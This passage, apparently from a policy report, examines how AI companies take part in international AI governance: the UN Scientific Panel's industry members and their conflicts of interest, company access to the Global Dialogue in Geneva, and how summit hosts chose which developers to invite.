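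The members also cited an estimate that 91 percent of notable AI models in 2025 came from the private sector. They wrote that private firms therefore make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and when to release a model. The firms set their own risk thresholds, as the Seoul commitments allowed, with no standard evaluation or outside verification.

Tucker and colleagues accused the Panel of using the kind of evidence it had warned about. They argued that the Panel relied heavily on material from developers or groups close to them for its claims about AI's capabilities, and had not explained how it corrected for this.

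The reference list gives them some support. The members cited documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind when describing developers' safety thresholds, and two Anthropic publications about its Mythos model when discussing cyberdefence. A company's policy is the right source for what that policy contains, but the company's account of how well its model performs is weaker evidence, because the company chooses which tests to run and which results to publish.

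The criticism is less convincing for the Panel's main charts of AI progress, which use data from Epoch AI and METR, two research organisations that do not sell AI models. They may depend on developers for access, but grouping them with developers obscures a useful distinction. The Panel could have helped readers by marking which findings came from a company, which from an outside tester using a company's model, and which from researchers who needed no permission.

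Another complaint was that the Panel had played down its disagreements. The members described the report as a broad consensus and wrote that none of them was expected to endorse every point. Readers therefore had no way to know whether, for example, Nickel and a university colleague disagreed about how to regulate open models. A record of dissent would make it easier to see whether members from companies tended to take the same side.

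The Panel's answer to the information problem was more contact with companies. It called platforms for structured dialogue between frontier developers, states and scientists "critical". It described the existing venues, including the AI summits, as partial and ad hoc, and suggested the UN as one promising host for a continuous exchange. Companies themselves would take part in such a dialogue, which might be more useful for obtaining data, because an employee serving in a personal capacity cannot promise that the employer will share anything.

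### Speaking to the Security Council

The Security Council, the UN's 15-member body for peace and security, has a simpler procedure. Rule 39 of its provisional rules allows it to invite people "whom it considers competent for the purpose" to supply information or other help. The state that holds the Council's monthly presidency usually proposes the speakers, and the other members normally accept them. If a member objects, the Council can vote. Because an invitation is a procedural matter, nine votes are enough and no permanent member can veto it.

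Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was one of two outside experts who spoke at the UN Security Council's first formal meeting on AI, which Britain chaired on 18 July 2023. The other, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, joined the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI three months later. Clark told the Council that governments could not leave the development of AI solely to private companies and should build their own capacity to test AI systems.

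Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and a professor at New York University, spoke to the Security Council on 19 December 2024, when the United States held the presidency. He argued for free and open-source foundation models and for regulation that would not hinder them. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford University professor who had recently co-founded the AI start-up World Labs, spoke at the same meeting.

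The Council returned to the subject in September 2025 under South Korea's presidency. The outside experts this time were Yoshua Bengio, who later became co-chair of the Scientific Panel, and Yejin Choi, a professor at Stanford.

Clark's and LeCun's advice fitted their employers' strategies. Anthropic kept its model weights private and presented itself as a developer that took testing seriously, while Meta released the weights of its main models. This does not make either man insincere, since LeCun had promoted open research for years and people often join companies whose views they share. But a diplomat who heard only Clark would have formed a very different idea of responsible AI policy from one who heard only LeCun.

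Rule 39 does not require speakers to disclose their interests or to speak in a personal capacity. But the Council's public meetings have a word-for-word record, and everyone in the room knew that Clark came from Anthropic. Outsiders can therefore compare what he said with what his company wanted, which they cannot do for a company employee on the Scientific Panel, whose contribution is merged into a joint text. A briefer also leaves after the meeting and has no part in drafting anything the Council may adopt.

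Executives gained another advisory role in July 2026, when the ITU set up a commission linked to its AI for Good summit. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, co-chairs it with President Paul Kagame of Rwanda, and the first members included Clark and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, according to Common Dreams, which drew on a report by Axios. Salesforce then had its chief scientist on the Scientific Panel and its chief executive co-chairing an ITU commission. It is hard to argue that Benioff or Jassy can advise on AI separately from the companies they run.

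### The argument over personal capacity

A promise to refuse instructions does not remove an employee's interest in the company. A research director at Meta knows without being told which findings would be awkward for Meta, may own shares in the company, and will probably want to keep working there after the three-year term ends. Critics of service in a personal capacity can therefore object to it without showing that companies give their employees orders.

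Defenders reply that the people who understand frontier systems best mostly work for the companies that build them. The 91 percent figure supports this, as does the Panel's own account of how little outsiders can see. A panel without anyone from industry might misunderstand how developers train and test their models, and companies could then dismiss its findings as uninformed.

This is a good argument for including some company researchers, but it does not explain the Panel's membership very well. If the aim had been to bring in knowledge of frontier models, the Panel would probably include someone from OpenAI or Anthropic, and perhaps more than one member whose biography mentions frontier AI. Most of the members with company ties know about other things, such as how to build language tools for Africa or use AI in hospitals. That knowledge is valuable for a panel with such a broad mandate,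 but people outside frontier companies have it too.

Company employees can also offer expertise without being able to share evidence. They can explain how developers usually run a safety test, but confidentiality rules will normally prevent them from revealing the results of an unpublished one. The resolution allows the Panel to consult outside experts, so it can also obtain expertise without giving anyone a seat. A company scientist could answer the Panel's questions, and members without that conflict of interest could write the text.

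The critics' case also has limits. Five employees cannot control a panel of 40, and their companies compete with one another or are in different businesses. University researchers can also depend on industry for grants or access to computing power, so excluding employees would not make the Panel free of company interests. The Panel also criticized "developer goodwill," which a company's public relations department would not have chosen to do. This counts against the idea that company members controlled the result, though it does not prove that they never softened a passage.

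Requiring members to serve in a personal capacity works reasonably well as a rule about representation, because it prevents companies from owning seats or instructing the people in them. It is much weaker as a safeguard against bias, so the lack of published declarations of interest or a recusal rule matters more than the number of company employees on the Panel. Both measures would let the Panel keep its industry experts and would also apply to academics with grants or shares.

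Tucker and colleagues assign this reform to the member states and the UN Secretariat, but individual members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could publish their own declarations without waiting for either. The Panel's next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report* page. The General Assembly can reconsider the terms of reference when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in the session that begins in September 2027.

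## How can companies take part in the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance?

Anyone from a company needed a letter from that company to attend the first session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Nobody could attend as an unaffiliated individual. Company employees on the UN's Scientific Panel, by contrast, serve as individuals.

### What the mandate gives companies

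UN members described the Dialogue as "involving Governments and all relevant stakeholders" in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. The General Assembly kept this phrase in resolution 79/325, which set up the Dialogue in August 2025. According to the United Nations' *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue*, participants are to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned, and hold open and inclusive discussions on AI governance. The mandate therefore allows companies to take part alongside governments, but only in discussions.

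Elsewhere, the Compact gives companies more duties than rights. Governments call on technology companies to respect human rights, assess how their products affect those rights, and develop accountability frameworks with public reports that others can audit. The Compact has no procedure for dealing with companies that ignore these appeals. It also invites companies to endorse it, but states had already settled the text, so endorsers cannot change it.

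Business groups tried to influence the resolution while states were negotiating it. In response to the first draft, the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) argued that a "multidisciplinary" Scientific Panel should include private-sector representatives because much AI expertise lies in the private sector. States did not write this into the final text. They also left "relevant stakeholders" undefined for the Dialogue, so the organisers had to decide who counted and how much time each group would get.

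The United States let the resolution pass by consensus, but later, in September 2025, White House official Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that Washington rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In Geneva, the US government took part only at working level, according to Brookings. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke there in favour of AI adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty.

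American companies could still register, because each company applied in its own name and did not need a place in its government's delegation.

### How a company got into the room

The ITU, a United Nations agency, told its member states in April 2026 that the Secretary-General had sent his formal invitation to heads of state and government. Companies had to apply instead, which made them less prominent than the executives whom governments invite to AI summits but meant they did not have to wait for a host to choose them.

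| Stage | What a company could do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations, from January 2026 | Take part in thematic, regional and online meetings | Shared with governments, civil society and academics |
| Written submission, from March | Answer a questionnaire about priorities, format and good practice | Up to 300 words per answer |
| Bid to co-chair a thematic session | Offer someone to help lead one of four discussions | The other co-chair came from a member state |
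| Registration, until 25 June | Send employees | A signed nomination letter, and confirmation by the organisers |
| Speaking | Sit on a panel, or sign up in advance to speak from the floor | Short slots; no speaking in the governmental segment |
| Side events | Join events around the formal sessions | No direct place in the official discussion |

The Dialogue's co-chairs were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. They asked for written contributions in a letter dated 18 March, according to the South Centre's *Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). They also invited governments and stakeholders to bid to co-chair the thematic sessions, according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*.

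Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* notes that non-governmental participants needed accreditation. For a company, this mostly meant sending the United Nations a copy of each person's passport or identity card and a letter signed by the head of the organisation or department. The organisers reviewed every request, including those from governments. But the registration page set no minimum company size and did not require companies to develop frontier models, so a start-up could meet the conditions as easily as Microsoft could.

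Travelling to Geneva was a bigger obstacle for some people. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, Linda Bonyo, the founder of Lawyers Hub in Kenya and co-chair of the session on human rights, told the plenary that visa refusals had kept out people who should have been there, including an AI worker. She said that the average African participant had spent €2,500 to get to Geneva, while some others had spent only €200. A large technology company can pay this or send someone from a European office, but a small company in Nairobi usually cannot.

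Companies had different rights in different sessions. In the high-level governmental segment, only heads of delegation and other senior government representatives could make statements. The draft plan opened this segment to stakeholders "to follow the discussion". In the thematic sessions, companies could speak alongside governments, and one of the two co-chairs came from outside government. The multistakeholder plenaries also included both ministers and other speakers.

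Governments got more of the second afternoon than the organisers had first planned, which left less time for stakeholders. The draft programme gave three hours to two joint plenaries for governments and stakeholders. The final programme gave the first 90 minutes to ministers for national statements left over from the first day, and the next 90 minutes to a single joint plenary.

### What business asked for

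The consultations received more than 1,500 written submissions from organisations and individuals, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, which means helping countries acquire the skills, data and computing power they need for AI. Most other groups ranked safety first. In more than 500 submissions, contributors asked for the process to continue beyond July.

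In this announcement, the ITU did not say what share of submissions came from companies or whether companies were among the groups that put safety first. Trade associations' submissions show more clearly what large parts of the industry wanted.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, spoke at an online consultation on 18 March. In remarks published by CCIA (2026), its representative Gabriel Delsol said the Dialogue should not move towards "negotiated outcomes, consensus text, or prescriptive recommendations". He preferred chair's summaries and collections of best practices. He also asked the co-chairs to leave out intellectual property and competition policy, which he said belonged in other forums.

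In its written submission, CCIA (2026) asked for industry to participate "on equal footing with governments", help set the agenda and stay involved between sessions. It argued that companies know which policies will work in practice because they build and deploy AI.

CCIA was asking for equality in a forum that it also wanted to keep from making binding decisions. These requests are compatible, because governments lose little by treating companies as equals in a meeting that adopts nothing, and attending carries little risk for companies. If the Dialogue started to negotiate rules, governments would have good reason to reserve the decisive stage for themselves, as they did when they drafted the Council of Europe's convention on AI.

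CCIA had asked the Dialogue to avoid intellectual property, but it used part of its own written submission to argue against rules that would make developers pay for publicly available training data. It also opposed requirements to disclose source code or keep data within a country. The questionnaire had, however, asked about gaps in governance, and these issues cost the association's members money. From the seven themes on offer, CCIA selected four priorities: safe AI, capacity-building, AI's wider social and economic effects, and the compatibility of national rules. It did not select human rights, transparency and human oversight, or open-source AI.

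The US Council for International Business, another trade body, made a milder case. It wanted a forum where governments, industry, civil society and technical experts would share practical experience to strengthen trust and build capacity (USCIB, 2026).

Civil society groups objected to the idea that all stakeholders are alike. The Global South Alliance (GSA 2026) asked the UN to distinguish civil society from other non-state participants because they do not have equal "power, access, or influence". On this view, giving all participants equal standing in the Dialogue would favour those who already have the most access elsewhere. The objection is reasonable, but it does not settle how much speaking time a company should get. The category "private sector" is also broad. CCIA itself said that small businesses were underrepresented, and the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Engaged, But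 Not Married Yet* rejects the premise of a unified private sector.

Others wanted companies to accept duties in return for taking part. In a joint submission, the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi and the Global Network Initiative (CCG and GNI, 2026) proposed that the Dialogue help develop concrete commitments by both states and companies, and create ways to hold them to account. This was nearly the opposite of CCIA's proposal, although GNI's members include technology companies.

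### Which companies came, and who spoke

More than 3,000 people took part in the first session, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. More than 1,000 stakeholder organisations also took part, a figure that combines companies with universities, civil society and international organisations. The higher figures Tammsaar gave at the closing ceremony, 4,200 participants and 1,800 entities, were for registrations.

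The United Nations' *Featured Attendees (2026)* (2026) names the most prominent guests. Several came from companies:

| Company | Featured attendee | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Brad Smith | Vice chair and president |
| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Chief responsible AI officer |
| Google | Yossi Matias | Vice president and head of Google Research |
| Infosys | Syed Quiser Ahmed | Head of the responsible AI office |
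| KT | Wanjin Park | Head of the responsible AI centre |
| Shutterstock | Alessandra Sala | Senior director of AI and data science |
| Amini | Kate Kallot | Founder and chief executive |
| Credal | Ravin Thambapillai | Co-founder and chief executive |
| Qhala | Shikoh Gitau | Founder and chief executive |

Microsoft was the only frontier developer on the list with one of its most senior leaders present. Crampton already knew the UN's work on AI from serving on the Secretary-General's advisory body. The list also includes employees of Microsoft and Google DeepMind who came to Geneva as members of the Scientific Panel.

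Nobody on the list represents OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon or xAI. These companies may still have attended, because the list covers only a small fraction of attendees. But the UN used the list to advertise the event, and would probably have included Sam Altman or Dario Amodei if either had agreed to come. Three weeks earlier, France had invited executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to the G7 summit in Évian, where technology executives had a working lunch with the leaders. Executives may have considered lunch with seven heads of government a better use of their time than a meeting of thousands.

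The main multistakeholder roundtable on the first day had no frontier developer on it either, so the companies that build the most powerful models did not have to answer questions there. According to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, a machine-made transcript, Whitney Baird, president of the American business group USCIB, moderated the discussion. The panellists were Nigeria's digital minister, the head of the United Nations University, a Chinese professor, Kallot of Amini, and Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Baird asked each of them to speak for no more than three minutes because the morning was running late.

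One of the co-chairs was Rashid Khan, a co-founder of the chatbot company Yellow.ai. He led the session on AI's social and economic effects with Gabon's digital minister, Marc-Alexandre Doumba. In his opening remarks, which appear in the United Nations' *AI opportunities and implications*, Khan said that states, industry, academics and civil society were meeting "on equal footing". That was a fair description of how his session was chaired. He and Doumba each had two minutes to report back to the final plenary.

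The Dialogue probably came closest to treating its participants alike in that plenary. The co-chairs largely alternated between government representatives and other speakers, all of whom had signed up beforehand, and the microphone cut off automatically when a speaker's time ran out. The chief executive of Current AI, the public-private partnership launched in Paris, spoke between the ministers of Chile and Russia. Those who did not get a turn could email their statements.

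Earlier in the afternoon, a panellist who works with AI companies had asked for governance that keeps up with technology and gives innovators an incentive to deploy AI responsibly. Austria's state secretary, by contrast, told the final plenary that voluntary guidelines were not enough and called for a binding global framework.

In his opening speech, Guterres had also proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge, under which companies could not release a system for use by children unless it had child-specific safety tests and independent oversight. He asked every major AI company to publish its systems' full environmental footprint and to run all its data centres on renewable energy by 2030. A company could have accepted publicly in the plenaries, which had room for announcements. But these remained requests, because the Dialogue has no procedure for companies to sign a pledge and nobody to check whether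 they keep it.

### AI for Good, in the same building

On the Dialogue's second day, the ITU opened its AI for Good Global Summit in the same Geneva exhibition centre, Palexpo. Companies can sponsor this summit, exhibit their products and speak on its programme. For the Dialogue itself, the ITU's April letter to member states asked whether their "country or organization" would help with the cost of hosting, but offered no speaking slot or other benefit in return.

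An event partnership can bring a company closer to senior officials than a slot in the Dialogue's plenary. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, appeared on an AI for Good panel with the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, and the heads of two UN agencies, according to GZERO Media's *Global Stage AI for Good Summit*. The panel was part of a series GZERO Media produces in partnership with Microsoft. A company that helps produce a series can suggest its own president as a speaker.

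The ITU's new AI for Good Global Commission first met on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended. Its members, about 44 in total, include heads of state, heads of UN agencies and executives from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Cohere, Qualcomm, Amazon and Anthropic. Amazon and Anthropic had executives on this smaller body but were not on the Dialogue's list of featured attendees. The commission said its priority was the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. Most technology companies can agree with governments on that subject without accepting any limits on their models.

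Critics have questioned how freely speakers can criticise the industry at such an event. Abeba Birhane, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin who studies the harms of AI, gave a keynote speech at AI for Good in July 2025. She said that shortly before the talk, organisers had pressed her to remove references to Israel and Palestine and some of her criticism of large technology companies. She gave a shortened version and published her account afterwards. The organisers replied that all speakers were welcome to share their personal views on the role of technology in society, but did not say whether they had asked for cuts.

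Birhane's account does not show that a sponsor prompted the request. The ITU is an organisation of states and had its own reasons to avoid a dispute about Gaza. But cutting criticism of companies is harder to explain this way, and an organiser that relies on corporate partners may try to protect them without being asked.

### What the co-chairs did with the discussion

The co-chairs published their summary some time after the session. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they saw agreement emerging in four areas:

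- AI could do a great deal for development if countries weigh its risks and build their own capacity.
- Countries remain divided by unequal access to infrastructure, computing power, data and skills, and closing these gaps will take investment and cooperation.
- Developers and governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
- "No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone."

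The fourth point gives companies a place in governing AI but leaves open whether they should help write rules or only follow them and provide information, so CCIA and Guterres could both accept it.

The summary calls for "interoperable approaches", as CCIA had asked, but the General Assembly had already put the compatibility of national rules on the agenda. The summary also emphasizes human rights, which were not among CCIA's four priorities. The industry got the summary it wanted instead of a negotiated text, but governments had chosen that format before CCIA supported it in its submission.

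Khan, a company speaker, opened his session by saying that "practical mechanisms" were missing, not ambition or principles. Tammsaar made the same point in almost the same words in his closing speech the next evening. He may have taken it from Khan's session, or both men may have used notes from the same secretariat. If it did come from Khan, it helped that he was a co-chair and had the job of collecting points for the summary. Most company representatives had at best a couple of minutes at the microphone.

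### New York in May 2027

Gill told the opening plenary that the New York session might take place on 3 and 4 May, alongside a UN forum on science and technology. His office will take over coordination from the ITU and UNESCO. According to participants in a Brookings discussion, the General Assembly has so far authorised only this one further session. A company that wants a permanent place in the Dialogue therefore also needs governments to renew the Dialogue.

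Tammsaar said that participants should arrive in New York with "named, supported, and result-oriented commitments" instead of restating principles. If the next co-chairs take up this idea, companies could make commitments there, as they did at Seoul. That would give companies more duties, and the UN would have to decide where to publish the commitments and who should check them.

Stakeholders began preparing for the second session soon after the first, in Geneva. Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* offers recommendations for making the second session more inclusive and rights-based. According to the group's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), it and its partner in Delhi also held a debriefing at the UN's Geneva headquarters straight after the Dialogue, and the participants included industry.

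Under resolution 79/325, the co-chairs of the second session will consult states to agree on common understandings about the priorities for international AI governance. These understandings will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact. The co-chairs must take stakeholders' contributions into account, but only governments will agree on the text.

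## Who decides which companies sit at the table?

The host government of each AI summit has decided which companies to invite, and no host has published its criteria. Velasco and colleagues describe participation as the host's "prerogative". One of them, Henry de Zoete, led the British government's work on the Bletchley Park summit. The United Nations has relied on accreditation instead, so a company's presence at the Global Dialogue depended mostly on whether it chose to attend.

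### Four lists compared

The table below compares the industry organisations that attended the Bletchley Park summit, the companies in its leaders' session, and the companies that signed the commitments at Seoul and New Delhi. The Seoul and New Delhi lists cover only signatories, so a company missing from them may still have attended. The New Delhi column is incomplete because The Asia Group names only 11 of the 13 signatories India counted. The Paris summit produced no comparable list.

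| Companies | Home state | Bletchley attendees | Bletchley leaders' session | Seoul signatories | New Delhi signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | United States | Yes | Yes | First 16 | Yes |
| Inflection AI, xAI | United States | Yes | Yes | First 16 | Not named |
| Mistral AI | France | Yes | Yes | First 16 | Not named |
| Cohere | Canada | Yes | No | First 16 | Yes |
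| IBM | United States | Yes | No | First 16 | Not named |
| Naver, Samsung Electronics | South Korea | Yes | No | First 16 | Not named |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | Yes, under academia | No | First 16 | Not named |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | No | No | First 16 | Not named |
| Zhipu AI | China | No | No | First 16 | Not named |
| NVIDIA | United States | Yes | No | Added in 2025 | Not named |
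| Magic | United States | No | No | Added in 2025 | Not named |
| MiniMax, 01.AI | China | No | No | Added in 2025 | Not named |
| Alibaba, Tencent | China | Yes | No | No | Not named |
| BharatGen, Gnani.ai, Sarvam AI, Soket | India | No | No | No | Yes |
| *Companies from the host country* | | 6 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| *Companies from China* | | 2 | 0 | 1, later 3 | 0 of the 11 named |

The other 23 industry entries on the UK government's list for Bletchley Park, including Adept and Trail of Bits, do not appear on any of the later lists.

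Six companies, all American, are on all four lists. Cohere missed only the leaders' session. Inflection, Mistral and xAI are missing only from the named signatories in New Delhi. Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive and most of its staff in March 2024, which explains Inflection's absence.

The six British companies at Bletchley Park were Arm, Conjecture, Darktrace, Faculty AI, Graphcore and Stability AI. None of them sat with the leaders. The company closest to being British in that group was Google DeepMind, which is American-owned. No British company was a signatory at the Seoul summit, which Britain co-hosted. India did much more for its own companies, which made up almost a third of the signatories in New Delhi.

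DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose cheap and capable models sent technology shares down in January 2025, is on none of the lists. Its absence from Bletchley Park is unsurprising, since it was only a few months old at the time. But British officials added two other Chinese companies to the Seoul list in February 2025, while the markets were still reacting to DeepSeek's app. Apple, Baidu and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, are also on none of the lists.

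### Why these companies and not others

The capability of a company's models best explains the core of the lists. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had some of the world's most capable models at the time of each summit, and a discussion of frontier AI without them would have made little sense. Capability explains the inclusion of Amazon and Microsoft less well, because in 2023 Microsoft relied mainly on OpenAI's models and Amazon's own models were well behind the leaders. But both companies sold computing power that other developers needed, and both had joined the White House commitments that the Bletchley organisers used as their starting point.

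A host may need the leading developers even when it wants to depend on them less. France was in this position when it hosted the G7 summit in June 2026, where Europeans wanted to limit American dominance of AI, according to ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026).

Hosts also make room for domestic companies they want to see succeed. India's technology ministry described the signatories in New Delhi as "13 leading global and Indian frontier model developers", according to Asianet Newsable (2026). There is little public evidence that most of the Indian companies were leading frontier developers. The Indian government had chosen 12 organisations, including Sarvam, Soket and Gnani, to build language models on Indian data. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that only Sarvam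 had published test results across several capabilities. It found no results for Soket and only one for Gnani, a score of 38 percent on a test of how well models call software functions.

Published test results gave evidence of capability for only one of these three Indian companies, though the other two may also have good models. State support fits the choice of signatories better, and it was a reasonable enough basis for a summit about languages and development. The ministry could have said so instead of calling all 13 companies frontier developers.

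Rivalry between states affects Chinese companies most. No summit is known to have required a home government's consent, and Zhipu signed at Seoul although China did not join the governments' texts. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department accused Zhipu of helping to modernise China's military and put it on the Entity List, so suppliers now need a licence to export American technology to the company. The restriction does not stop anyone from signing a pledge. British officials kept Zhipu on the Seoul list and added MiniMax and 01.AI about three weeks after the US listing.

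But the restriction gives a host that wants American chips and investment a reason to be careful about appearing on stage with Zhipu. During the New Delhi summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance that aims to secure semiconductor supply chains and counter Chinese AI efforts. Nolan lists Britain and South Korea among the existing members, so three of the four governments that have hosted AI summits are now members. None of the companies known to have signed in New Delhi is Chinese, although China's government endorsed the summit's declaration. Rivalry could explain this, but the summit also fell in the week of the Chinese New Year, and India may have invited Chinese companies that declined. Brookings saw a widening divide between the United States and China across the AI summits of summer 2026.

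But diplomatic balance favors including companies from other countries, because a list with only American companies would make an international summit look less international. Velasco and colleagues call the Seoul commitments the first "genuinely global agreement" among advanced AI companies from such a wide range of places. The additions of February 2025 also strengthened an indirect link to Alibaba and Tencent, two Chinese companies that had attended Bletchley Park but never signed at Seoul. According to MLex, both had backed MiniMax, and Tencent and Alibaba companies had backed Zhipu.

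This balance has mostly been among countries that already have well-funded AI companies. Rise Networks, from Nigeria, was the only African entry on Bletchley's industry list, which had no Latin American entries. None of the companies known to have signed at Seoul or New Delhi comes from either region.

Some companies decline invitations. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had turned down an invitation to the Paris summit, and that Chinese authorities were advising AI leaders not to travel to the United States. Outsiders cannot tell whether Liang decided freely. DeepSeek was willing to make some promises, since it had joined a set of safety commitments that a Chinese industry alliance organised in December 2024.

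Mistral's absence from the named signatories in New Delhi is harder to interpret. Fortune's *AI investments surge in India as tech leaders convene for Delhi summit* (2026) listed its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, among the expected guests, and he gave a speech at the summit. "Arthur" is not among the twelve first names in Digital Watch's transcript of the signing ceremony, but the transcript garbles other names. Mensch may have declined to sign, or Mistral may be one of the two signatories that The Asia Group does not name.

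### What would happen under a published rule

A published rule would make invitations easier to predict and challenge, but hosts would still have to decide what to reward. Suppose a host in late 2026 considered three simple rules for inviting companies to its leaders' session.

The host could admit the developers of the two highest-ranked models on the Intelligence Index, published by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. It could instead admit companies whose AI products have at least a billion users. Or it could let each home state send one company, which would fill seven seats, since the companies in the table above come from seven home states. Suppose that Anthropic and OpenAI have the two top models, and that OpenAI and Google have each passed a billion users.

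| Rule | Who enters | Who drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of the two top models on the Intelligence Index | Anthropic and OpenAI | Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and every company from outside the United States |
| At least a billion users | OpenAI and Google; Meta and perhaps Microsoft if AI features inside other products count | Very probably Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses, along with Mistral, Cohere and the Indian companies |
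| One company per home state | Mistral for France, Cohere for Canada, and one company each from the United States, China, India, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates | At least five of the six American companies that are on all four lists |

OpenAI meets both the capability rule and the user rule, but under the national rule, which gives each country one seat, it could lose the American seat to Google or Anthropic. Mistral and Cohere would qualify only under the national rule. None of these rules admits all six companies that have been on every list so far, so a host that wanted to keep the current group would have to write a rule specifically to include them.

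Small changes in wording would also change which companies qualify. Extending the capability rule from two models to ten would probably bring in Google and might bring in a Chinese developer. If the user rule had required only 100 million monthly users, ByteDance and DeepSeek would both have qualified in 2025. The host would have to decide whether a person who sees an AI summary above their search results counts as a user.

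Companies could influence their own eligibility as well. A public index ranks only models that testers can use, so a company that withheld its most dangerous model would get no credit for that model, although governments would have good reason to want the company to take part. A user rule would reward companies for adding AI to products that people already have. The national rule is harder for companies to manipulate, but it would let the home government choose instead of the host. An American administration in dispute with one developer could choose a different one.

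The three rules also suit different meetings. Choosing companies by capability makes sense for a session on testing new models, and choosing them by user numbers makes sense for one on child safety or jobs. One company per state would suit a meeting meant to show broad support, but would be a poor way to find the people who know most about a particular danger.

### Four models for choosing participants

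In a policy memo written shortly before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues compared four models for choosing participants. They designed the models mainly for states, but a host could also apply them to companies.

| Model | How it works | Main advantages | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host-driven | The host decides, possibly after consulting the previous and next hosts | Quick decisions and an agenda suited to the guests | Attendance changes from year to year, and the host may favour its friends |
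| Curated | Members qualify under criteria set in advance | Continuity, focused discussion and a clear way to join | Powerful states may dominate, and fair criteria are hard to agree on |
| Blended | A permanent core group, plus guests chosen by the host | Stability with room for new voices | Tension between core members and guests |
| Universal | Every country may take part | Broad legitimacy | Slow decisions, weaker results and a sprawling agenda |

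The hosts chose which companies attended the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits. At the New Delhi summit, almost any company that wanted a stand in the exhibition could have one, but the organisers still decided who appeared with Modi on the leaders' day.

Under a curated model, a company could at least find out why it had not qualified. The memo's suggested criteria for states include the development of AI and regulatory frameworks, as well as "FLOP?" (question mark in the original). FLOP measures computation, and regulators already use the amount needed to train a model as a rough sign of its capability. The question mark is appropriate because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation.

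A blended model would in one respect suit companies better than states, because the host could keep a small group of frontier developers for continuity and add others by subject, such as a chip designer for a discussion of export controls or a maker of children's apps for one on child safety. But a permanent place is valuable in itself, so the core companies would have reason to oppose a rule that might remove them.

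### The two-track proposal

Velasco and colleagues recommend combining the curated and blended models in two tracks. Track 1 would deal with the governance of advanced AI, including cross-border risks. Its members would be states selected by criteria such as AI capabilities, concentration of experts, regulation and jurisdiction over leading developers. Track 2 would discuss how AI can serve the public interest, with a wider set of countries proposed by the host or a committee of Track 1 members.

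The leading AI companies would join Track 1. If only countries could be members, companies could have observer status, which would be clearly better than depending on each host's invitation.

The proposal is less clear about what the observers would do. One passage describes a core group of countries, "along with major AI companies with an observer status", that would drive discussions and forge agreements. In a later summary, countries and major companies would meet for "decision-making on advanced AI governance". Elsewhere, only the countries in Track 1 set its agenda. Observers normally have no part in decisions, so a host adopting the plan would first need to settle whether the companies would have one.

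The memo also sets no criteria for choosing the companies. It says in one place that including companies seems "somewhat easier" than choosing states, because only a handful of companies work on advanced AI. In another, it acknowledges that deciding which countries and companies are leading in AI is "not straightforward". The second statement is closer to the truth, because the list of companies in the worked example changed considerably with each rule.

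Most of the memo's 30 authors worked at universities, research institutes or non-profits, including several in China, so it was not an industry proposal. But two worked for Google DeepMind: Don Wallace, a main co-author who worked on policy and strategy, and Joslyn Barnhart, a senior research scientist. Google would likely benefit from the proposal because it would be an obvious candidate for one of the observer seats. Another author, Nicolas Miailhe, was co-founder and chief executive of PRISM Eval, a Paris start-up that tests advanced AI models and could gain business if summits led to more testing. The memo states that authorship does not imply agreement with every recommendation.

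### Objections to a smaller table

A closed group of states and leading companies would leave out people with a strong interest in the outcome. The memo gives major companies a place in Track 1 but offers no comparable status to civil society groups, smaller companies or people who build products on other developers' models. It presents the Paris working groups as one way to include outsiders. Through them, a consumer group could contribute to the preparations, while OpenAI could observe the negotiation itself.

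A rule based on the most capable models would also tend to favour companies that keep their models closed. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, and Stability AI, which released its own, were both at Bletchley Park but are on none of the later lists. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot withdraw people's copies or monitor their use. Governments discussing dangerous models therefore need to hear from these developers, even if their models are some months behind the most capable ones.

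The objection from the Global South goes further. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) argues that a small group of Western states and technology corporations already dominates AI governance. It names Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Baidu among the companies whose products set standards that others must follow. Wealthier states and companies can use their advantage in AI to gain influence over its governance, and then use that influence to protect their advantage.

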